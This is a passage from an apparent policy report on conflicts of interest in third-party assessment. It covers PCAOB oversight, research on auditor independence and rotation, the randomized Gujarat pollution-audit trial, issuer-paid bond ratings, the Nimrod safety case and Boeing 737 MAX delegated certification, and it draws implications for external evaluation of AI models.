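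The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, the levy by 18.4% to $306 million and the chair's pay by 52% (CFO Dive). The board has now approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). These cuts are moderate, and the board expected to lose only 47 of its 864 staff during 2026 (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*). Atkins argues that the lower salaries suit a public service and says that the board's mission "remains crucial".

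Enforcement fell more sharply. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counted 28 completed actions over auditing in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards. Williams may have hurried to finish cases before leaving, which could explain some of the drop. In August 2026 the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

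The board has also loosened QC 1000, a new standard for firms' quality controls. The original version required firms with more than 100 public clients to appoint at least one outsider to oversee their controls with "independent judgment", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. The board first delayed the standard by a year, to 15 December 2026. Atkins had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms, according to a Reuters report cited in *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026). In September 2026 the board dropped the outsider requirement, subject to the SEC's approval, and said the changes would reduce costs without compromising its mission (PCAOB, 2026).

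The board's new leaders also want inspections to focus more on firms' quality controls. This is reasonable, because good controls can improve even the audits that inspectors don't review. But if inspectors examine fewer audits as a result, they will have less evidence of whether the controls work.

### Which reforms have causal support

The case for banning consulting rests mostly on correlations, and the findings conflict. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied about 3,000 companies that disclosed their auditors' fees in early 2001. Companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' judgment.

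DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied more than 1,100 companies in financial distress and found no significant link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern warning. But fewer than 100 of these companies received a first warning, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Both results could be right. An auditor might let a valued client improve its reported profits a little, yet refuse to hide the danger of bankruptcy because doing so would lead to lawsuits when the client failed. The first result could also have a more innocent explanation, since growing or reorganising companies may both buy more advice and have more unusual accounts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that much of the link with accruals disappeared once they adjusted for companies' performance.

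Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) used a more concrete sign of failure, whether a company later had to correct its accounts. They found no significant link with fees for financial software or internal auditing, two services Congress had banned. These studies don't show that the ban was useless. Andersen's advice on the Enron partnerships is a good reason not to let firms check their own work, even if consulting does no harm in the average company.

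We know of no study that cleanly separates the effects of the audit committee and the waiting period from those of everything else that changed in 2002.

The evidence on partner rotation is better but conflicting. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China required more corrections to clients' accounts before publication in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. This suggests that partners work harder when they know a colleague will soon see their work, and that new partners notice problems their predecessors missed. However, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found little sign in PCAOB data on American partners that audits got worse as a partner's term went on or improved after a change of partner.

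Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest going further and rotating the whole audit firm. Sarbanes-Oxley only ordered a study of the idea. The US General Accounting Office (2003), which carried it out, warned of higher costs and recommended waiting to see how the other reforms worked. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member countries may allow longer.

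Italy has required rotation for much longer, with auditors serving up to three terms of three years each. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that Italian auditors became more conservative in their final term, when they could not be reappointed. This is fairly direct evidence that the hope of keeping a client makes auditors more lenient. But Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of the audited accounts was lower during a new auditor's first three years than later, perhaps because the auditor was still learning about the company.

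Evidence from other countries gives little support for compulsory rotation. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) compared audits from before and after Spain repealed its rotation rule, and found no evidence that the rule had made auditors more willing to issue going-concern warnings. However, Spain had never enforced the rule. In South Korea, Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that rotation raised fees without significantly improving audits.

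The strongest causal evidence is for public inspection. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups performed similarly before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

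This design avoids much of the selection problem in the studies of consulting fees, because an auditor's home government, rather than the auditor or its client, decided whether inspectors could enter. Other conditions may still have changed differently across the countries at the same time. A second study, *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020), compared American auditors whose inspections began at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Investors could be mistaken, so Lamoreaux's results are better evidence that the audits themselves improved.

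Much of the benefit that Lamoreaux measured probably came from the threat of inspection, since inspectors look at only a small share of audits. That threat can weaken quickly. If auditors come to believe the PCAOB will drop findings when they object, or will rarely impose penalties, some of the improvement could disappear even with the same number of inspections. Clients chose and paid the auditors in both of Lamoreaux's groups, so his study shows that inspection can make opinions stricter while the conflict of interest remains, but it can't show how much leniency was left.

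## Two changes in who pays: pollution audits in Gujarat and bond ratings

Public inspectors check the work of American auditors, but companies still choose and pay those auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the pollution regulator stopped a randomly chosen half of a group of factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors then filed about 80% fewer false reports and that the factories polluted less. Random assignment removes the selection problem that weakens most of the evidence on fairness opinions and company audits. The researchers also had fresh measurements of the pollution, so they could tell how accurate each report was.

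### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the trial's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

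The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could take on no more than 15 factories a year. The board could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. Neither the compulsory rotation nor the threat of being struck off did much good.

The low prices show that some auditors were doing little work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the board was not following up on them.

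### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010 the researchers changed the rules for 233 of them:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each factory by lot, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Pooled payment: a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and leave a small profit.
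- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges did not compete for this audit work.
- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

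The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these factories without warning the auditors, so the researchers could measure how accurate ordinary reports were.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for suspended particles, the tiny solids and droplets in the factories' boiler smoke. The table shows how many readings were just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

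| Who took the reading | Factories that hired their own auditor | Factories with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers | 19% | 14% |

At factories that hired their own auditor, auditors reported only 7% of readings above the limit, while back-checkers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checkers' readings did not, as they would have if the cause were innocent, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply. Back-checkers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. This suggests that some auditors made up safe-looking readings without measuring anything, since inventing a reading costs less than taking one.

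Auditors arranged their visits in advance and back-checkers did not, so some factories may have run cleaner on audit days. That could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings. But it can't easily explain why the gap was much smaller at factories with assigned auditors, because those auditors also arranged their visits in advance.

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points. In a typical year, about 30% of factories in each group filed no report. This could have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for the kinds of factories that filed made little difference.

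Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it than when a factory had hired it, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result. This is unusually direct evidence that conflicts of interest make auditors report more favourably, although the new rules also brought better pay and closer checking.

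About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories whose auditors had been assigned. J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes this as a 28% cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

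Only the dirtiest factories seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain why, since a factory slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

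### Which change did the work?

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they thought some would fail alone. If a government only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If it only added back-checks, auditors could still attract clients with a reputation for leniency. If it only assigned auditors, a factory could still bribe the one it got. These arguments for combining the changes are sensible, but the trial did not test them. A government that adopts pooled payment alone can't assume it will get most of the benefit.

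Accuracy pay, one part of the package, probably made the assigned auditors more truthful. During the first year, their pollution readings drifted downwards, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began in the second year, these readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while readings at the other factories stayed flat. The factories with assigned auditors are unlikely to have all suddenly got dirtier.

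However, the researchers did not randomise who received accuracy pay, and other things changed too. They had shown each auditor how the formula would score the first year's readings, and some auditors may have improved because they now knew someone was scoring them. The number of audit firms in the scheme also rose from 18 to 27. Accuracy pay can't fully explain the trial's success either, because assigned auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year.

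Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks help by themselves. Auditors who had recently faced a surprise back-check at a factory that hired them later reported more accurately at such factories. This fits the finding that public inspection made company auditors stricter.

The low prices and the clustering suggest that many of the auditors were knowingly making up results. The trial is therefore better evidence about dishonest assessors than about sincerely biased ones. Paying for accuracy may have less effect on assessors who already believe their readings are right.

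### Why Gujarat was a favourable case

The package worked in a setting where honesty was fairly easy to check. Auditors measured physical quantities with standard methods, so a back-checker could repeat a reading and compare the results. The law set a limit for each pollutant. The reports went to a regulator that could act on them by shutting a factory down. There were also plenty of qualified auditors, since 42 firms worked at the factories in the first year and more firms wanted to join the scheme than it needed.

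Some AI assessments share these features. If an evaluator reports that a model failed a fixed set of hacking tests, someone else can run the same tests on the same version of the model. In one way this is easier than checking a factory, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But nobody can back-check a claim that a model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is below one in ten million. A second expert could only offer another opinion, and paying evaluators to match it would reward agreement rather than accuracy.

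Random assignment would also be harder with only a few competent evaluators, each of whom needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing should last longer than a year.

Cost is a weaker objection, because Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including what factories spent on cleaning up, and put the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also note that two years may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

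### From the trial to a statewide rule

The board approved a revised audit scheme in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped fund the trial. Software now assigns auditors to factories at random, so the regulator's staff can't steer a factory towards a friendly auditor. Academic auditors recheck some of the work. Factories pay for their audits again, but they have lost most of their leverage because they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fixed fee.

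J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* presents the new rules as part of what the researchers tested, and descriptions of the 2015 scheme don't mention paying auditors for accuracy. The statewide scheme could therefore be less effective than the trial, particularly if back-checks become rare or predictable.

Gujarat also had unusual political conditions. According to 3ie, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old system was failing, and the courts and local activists were pressing for less pollution. Companies that are happy with lenient assessors would presumably fight harder to keep the right to choose them.

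India's national government has since adopted part of the idea. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 provide for auditors to be assigned at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

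The American bond market changed in the opposite direction in the 1970s. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, from AAA for the safest down to D. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers (the borrowers) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to estimate the effect of the switch. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A stronger economy or safer companies should have raised both agencies' ratings, so a rise in S&P's ratings relative to Moody's is more likely to come from a change at S&P.

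Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's, but afterwards there was no difference. S&P's ratings had risen by about a fifth of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by one category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and more to gain from a better rating.

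This is good evidence that the switch raised S&P's ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them wrong. Moody's was already charging issuers, so S&P's ratings rose to match those of an agency with the same conflict of interest. S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying. Something else at S&P, such as its methods, may also have changed in the same years. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. This made high ratings from both agencies more valuable, so it is unlikely to explain why S&P caught up with Moody's.

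A more serious rival explanation is that issuers gave S&P better information once they were its clients. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Companies that received their more optimistic ratings also tended to make higher profits later.

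Better information alone should have lowered some ratings and raised others. It could still have raised the average if S&P had previously given companies lower ratings when it lacked information about them. This might also explain why ratings rose most for weaker companies, since private information probably matters more when it is unclear whether a borrower can repay. Both explanations could be partly right, because an agency that works closely with a paying client may learn more about the client and also judge it more leniently. The same trade-off applies to an evaluator working inside an AI company.

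### Is it better if investors pay?

Modern comparisons don't clearly favour either investor-paid or issuer-paid ratings. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

Investors can also want lenient ratings. Regulations often require an institution to hold more capital against a poorly rated bond, so an institution that wants the higher interest on a risky bond benefits if an agency rates it highly. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which fits this explanation. Changing who pays helps only if the new payer wants an accurate assessment. An AI developer's business customers might not always want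 one if they are eager to use a model and need a certificate to satisfy their own regulators.

Concern for their reputation may also restrain rating agencies. Sam Bonsall, who co-wrote a later study of bond ratings, told Penn State that agencies act responsibly "because they have a reputation to maintain". That argument looks stronger for ordinary corporate bonds than for the mortgage securities central to the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Agencies rated many of those securities AAA and later downgraded them, often to below investment grade, while corporate bond ratings reportedly held up better.

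By early 2007, Moody's earned 53% of its revenue from rating mortgage securities and similar products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). Issuers could also shop for the agency with the most favourable view. But the agencies, like many others, believed house prices would keep rising, so some of their optimism was probably an honest mistake.

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of rating errors that are harder to explain as honest mistakes. Within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. So at least part of the agency understood the risk better than its published ratings showed.

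### The plan for a board to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a system similar to the Gujarat reform, but only for mortgage securities and other structured products, which pool many loans. Senator Al Franken was its main proponent, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). An issuer would have had to ask a new Credit Rating Agency Board for its initial rating, and the board would have chosen the agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation. Investor representatives would have held most of the board's seats.

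The text, reprinted in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), would have barred the board from considering which agency the issuer preferred. The issuer would still have paid, but only a "reasonable fee". The board would have reviewed each agency's accuracy every year and could have given the more accurate ones more work, which would have been a form of pay for accuracy.

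The final Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July, weakened the plan. It required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which let the SEC decide that no system was necessary. In December 2012 the SEC's staff compared three options and recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC never wrote the rule, although the instruction remains in Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

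The staff's main concern was that issuers could still shop for ratings, because the Senate plan let them buy additional ones. An issuer that was assigned a strict agency could pay two lenient ones and advertise their ratings. But investors would still have seen the assigned rating, which the plan required issuers to identify clearly. That is an improvement on a system in which an issuer can quietly drop the strict agency. The objection is stronger where a regulation or contract accepts any agency's rating, since the issuer then needs only one favourable rating.

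Staff also worried that some agencies would not take part. The three largest agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding ratings for structured products, so a lottery would have had either very few entrants or several with little experience. Congress had also asked the SEC to consider whether investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved. The Senate plan would have put a disclaimer on every rating to prevent this.

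A more basic criticism is that removing a reason to inflate ratings doesn't make an agency good at rating. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* points out that issuers sold little new subprime mortgage debt after June 2007, so S&P had little new business to gain by keeping its old ratings high. If those ratings were still too high, the hope of fees can't fully explain it. An agency may also be slow to downgrade to avoid admitting a mistake, and using a lottery to choose which agency gives the first rating would not prevent that.

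The board's accuracy reviews might have helped, but bond ratings are much harder to back-check than pollution readings. In a boom almost every borrower repays, so a lenient agency and a strict one can have the same record for years. The board would have learned which agency was more accurate only in a crisis, after investors had bought the bonds.

Congress also tried to make the agencies liable for misleading ratings, in the same way as accountants and other experts whose opinions appear in official documents for investors. In response, the three largest agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings in those documents. This threatened to shut down the market for new mortgage securities, so the SEC in effect suspended the requirement. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2024 that the suspension was still in place. Regulators who depend on a few assessors may struggle to impose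 terms that those assessors dislike. A government that required outside checks of AI models could face the same problem if only two or three evaluators could do them.

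## Engineering safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Several British industries have long required safety cases, structured arguments that AI developers have since borrowed. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). It spread after disasters such as the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). Many existing safety standards were fixed codes (Kelly, 2011, *Introduction to Safety Cases*). A company could follow every code without asking whether its own plant was safe. From September 2002, Britain also required safety cases for military aircraft.

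### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received a fire warning. Six minutes after the warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. The crew could not have put the fire out, because it was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, as Haddon-Cave (2013) explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*.

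Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated the loss for the Defence Secretary. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and that a hot-air duct had ignited it. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

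### How the safety case missed the danger

The Nimrod's safety case should have found the problem. The safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) hired BAE Systems to do most of the work. BAE had succeeded the companies that designed and modified the aircraft, so it was checking its predecessors' decisions.

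Haddon-Cave found that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The MOD's project team failed to read BAE's reports carefully. It then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

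The MOD was also paying QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser. QinetiQ sent someone who had been inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. QinetiQ was independent of BAE, but its customer was the project team that wanted the safety case finished, which may have made it more compliant. However, the review also describes carelessness, and a more independent adviser would also have missed H73 if it hadn't read the reports.

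Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it looks when the accident is rare. If the true risk of a catastrophic fire were one in every 20,000 flights, a fleet would still have a 61% chance of making 10,000 flights without one. The record also became a poorer guide to future risk as the aircraft aged and the RAF began flying them much harder in the late 1990s. Nobody reconsidered the assumption even after a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished.

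Haddon-Cave thought the problems went well beyond the Nimrod. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained that outside consultants often wrote military safety cases without ever seeing the equipment, and padded them partly to justify their invoices. The cases tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted. Auditors mostly checked whether the authors had followed the right process, so a bad argument could pass an audit.

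### What the Ministry of Defence changed

That December, Haddon-Cave noted that the MOD had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. Several were only "agreed in principle", which left room for changes. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* describes what had happened by 2012.

| Recommendation | What the MOD did |
|---|---|
| Create an independent regulator for military airworthiness | Set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010 |
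| Stop outsourcing safety cases to industry | Gave ownership to "duty holders", the officers responsible for operating the aircraft, but still relied on manufacturers for the initial design case |
| Have the regulator own each safety case | Had the regulator audit the cases instead |
| Give maintainers and operators a major role | Required their involvement, which the panel found was increasing |
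| Rename safety cases "Risk Cases" | Rejected the new name as confusing |

Involving the people who fly and repair an aircraft is sensible, because they know how it behaves in practice and some of them will be on board if it fails. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. The audit panel did not examine in detail whether the new safety cases were shorter or more consistent, so its report is mainly evidence that the MOD changed its rules and can't show whether the arguments improved.

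Having a developer's own staff write the safety case also solves less of the problem for AI than for aircraft. The staff know the model better than a consultant would, but they bear only a small part of the risk a dangerous model would create.

### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made a more basic criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias can affect an author who has no financial stake in the answer, and commissioning makes it worse by giving the author a reason to want the system to be found safe.

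Leveson argued on an engineering mailing list in 2014 that reviewers suffer from the same bias. They start from the author's argument and may accept it because it sounds good. She also doubted that regulators could hire enough people able to judge whatever kind of argument a company submitted. Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore oil installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She preferred prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator sets specific requirements based on past experience, because it needs fewer experts and leaves companies less freedom to choose a convenient argument.

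Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists and propose ways to reduce it. Hawkins wants authors to stop after each step of the argument and look for challenges to it before continuing. In his example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The author divides this into a claim about each hazard, such as low blood sugar or infection, and then tries to undermine each claim.

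Hawkins calls a challenge a rebuttal if it is evidence that a claim is false, such as a past failure of a kind the author had called impossible. He calls it undercutting if it challenges the reasoning behind the claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. On the Nimrod, the 2004 duct rupture could have been used to rebut any claim that the ducts were sound. The fleet's heavier use undercut the argument based on its 30-year record.

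Safety engineers call both kinds of challenge "defeaters". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes that a safety case should count as incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt. Under this rule, BAE could not have presented its case as finished while 40% of the hazards were still open. But the MOD's team could still have accepted H73 as "Tolerable", because the rule doesn't ensure that anyone judges the doubt correctly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends that authors also record why they dismissed each defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

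Another proposal is to state how much confidence the evidence deserves. Hawkins would keep this separate from the main argument about risk, because mixing the two produces long documents that obscure the danger. A number for confidence can be useful because small doubts add up. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent claims, and its authors are 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the authors persuade themselves that they are 99% sure of each, it rises to about 90%. It would be hard to prove 99% wrong for any single claim, which is why *Defeater Cards* warns that confidence figures can create an illusion of rigour.

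The remaining proposal is to have someone else attack the argument. Hawkins's method includes an independent review, which can happen several times while the argument is being written. But QinetiQ's example shows that calling someone an independent adviser achieves nothing by itself. The reviewer needs time, access and a reason to find faults, and someone should check that they have done the review.

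There is little evidence on how well these remedies work. Structured checking made no significant difference in the German experiment on psychologists, so it may not help much with safety cases either. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

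Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases and support their use, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main study of whether safety cases are effective relied on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners judged their own methods. Reports of successful projects are little better than anecdotes. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence. Such evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare and no company will build the same system twice to compare two ways of assuring it.

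Comparing accident rates between countries or industries doesn't settle whether safety cases improve safety. British workplaces have a good safety record, but Leveson points out that it was already exceptional a century before safety cases. She also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, but Peter Wilkinson challenged this claim in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*.

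Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, replied to Leveson that countries differed in too many ways to work out which form of regulation was safer. He suggested smaller experiments, such as telling some reviewers beforehand that a system is probably safe and seeing whether they miss more errors. That would resemble the experiment on forensic psychologists and would be fairly cheap to run on AI safety cases. Rae thought that good safety cases should work at least as well as prescriptive rules, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently used them properly.

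Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them as an aid to thinking. This is plausible, since the Nimrod work recorded the fatal hazard and a competent team could have acted on it. Nimrod also shows that a bad safety case can do harm, because people who believe somebody has checked an aircraft may stop looking for problems themselves.

### How Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft

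Leveson cited civil aviation as an example of a safer approach, where manufacturers must follow specific procedures and meet detailed standards. But someone still has to decide whether an aircraft meets those requirements, and in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

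The FAA has a practical reason to rely on manufacturers' staff. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that much of the knowledge needed to judge a new aircraft comes from the experience of building it, so a regulator can't fully assess the technology from outside and has to judge whether it can trust the people who assess it. The same difficulty could lead an AI regulator to rely on a developer's staff.

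The 737 MAX shows how that trust can fail. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled, and it added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars.

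Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault quickly, and federal guidance suggested this would take about four seconds. But one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

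Some authorized representatives had seen the danger. One asked colleagues about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, both central to the crashes. The concerns did not lead to adequate changes, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA, according to the committee's findings, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The representative therefore met only the first of the two conditions in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, which are discovering a problem and reporting it.

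When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing therefore had a warning about two years before the first crash, though the survey doesn't show how often representatives gave in to the pressure or whether the pressure affected MCAS. The committee noted in July 2020 that the FAA had opened investigations in June 2019 and March 2020 into possible violations of the delegation programme, reportedly involving undue pressure.

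Besides the weakness in delegation, the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. That would not have been prevented if the FAA had employed every representative itself.

### The 2020 reforms and whether the pressure eased

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with representatives' work for the FAA. The FAA must now approve each representative individually and assign its own staff to advise them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical new features.

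Early signs were discouraging. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 representatives, and 35% described problems such as pressure or obstacles to their independence. That figure is hard to compare with the 39% in 2016 because the questions were different and the sample was small. Even if the FAA chose the 32 at random, the true share could plausibly have been from about 20% to 50%.

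In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act gave a more mixed assessment. Boeing had reorganised the unit so that ordinary managers had fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that help decide who is laid off in a downturn. We expect these to be the most important means of pressure as long as Boeing remains the employer.

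In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee allegedly pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. It is mildly encouraging that the representative made that finding and that the case came to light. But the proposed fine was a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, so it is a weak deterrent to a manager worried about late deliveries.

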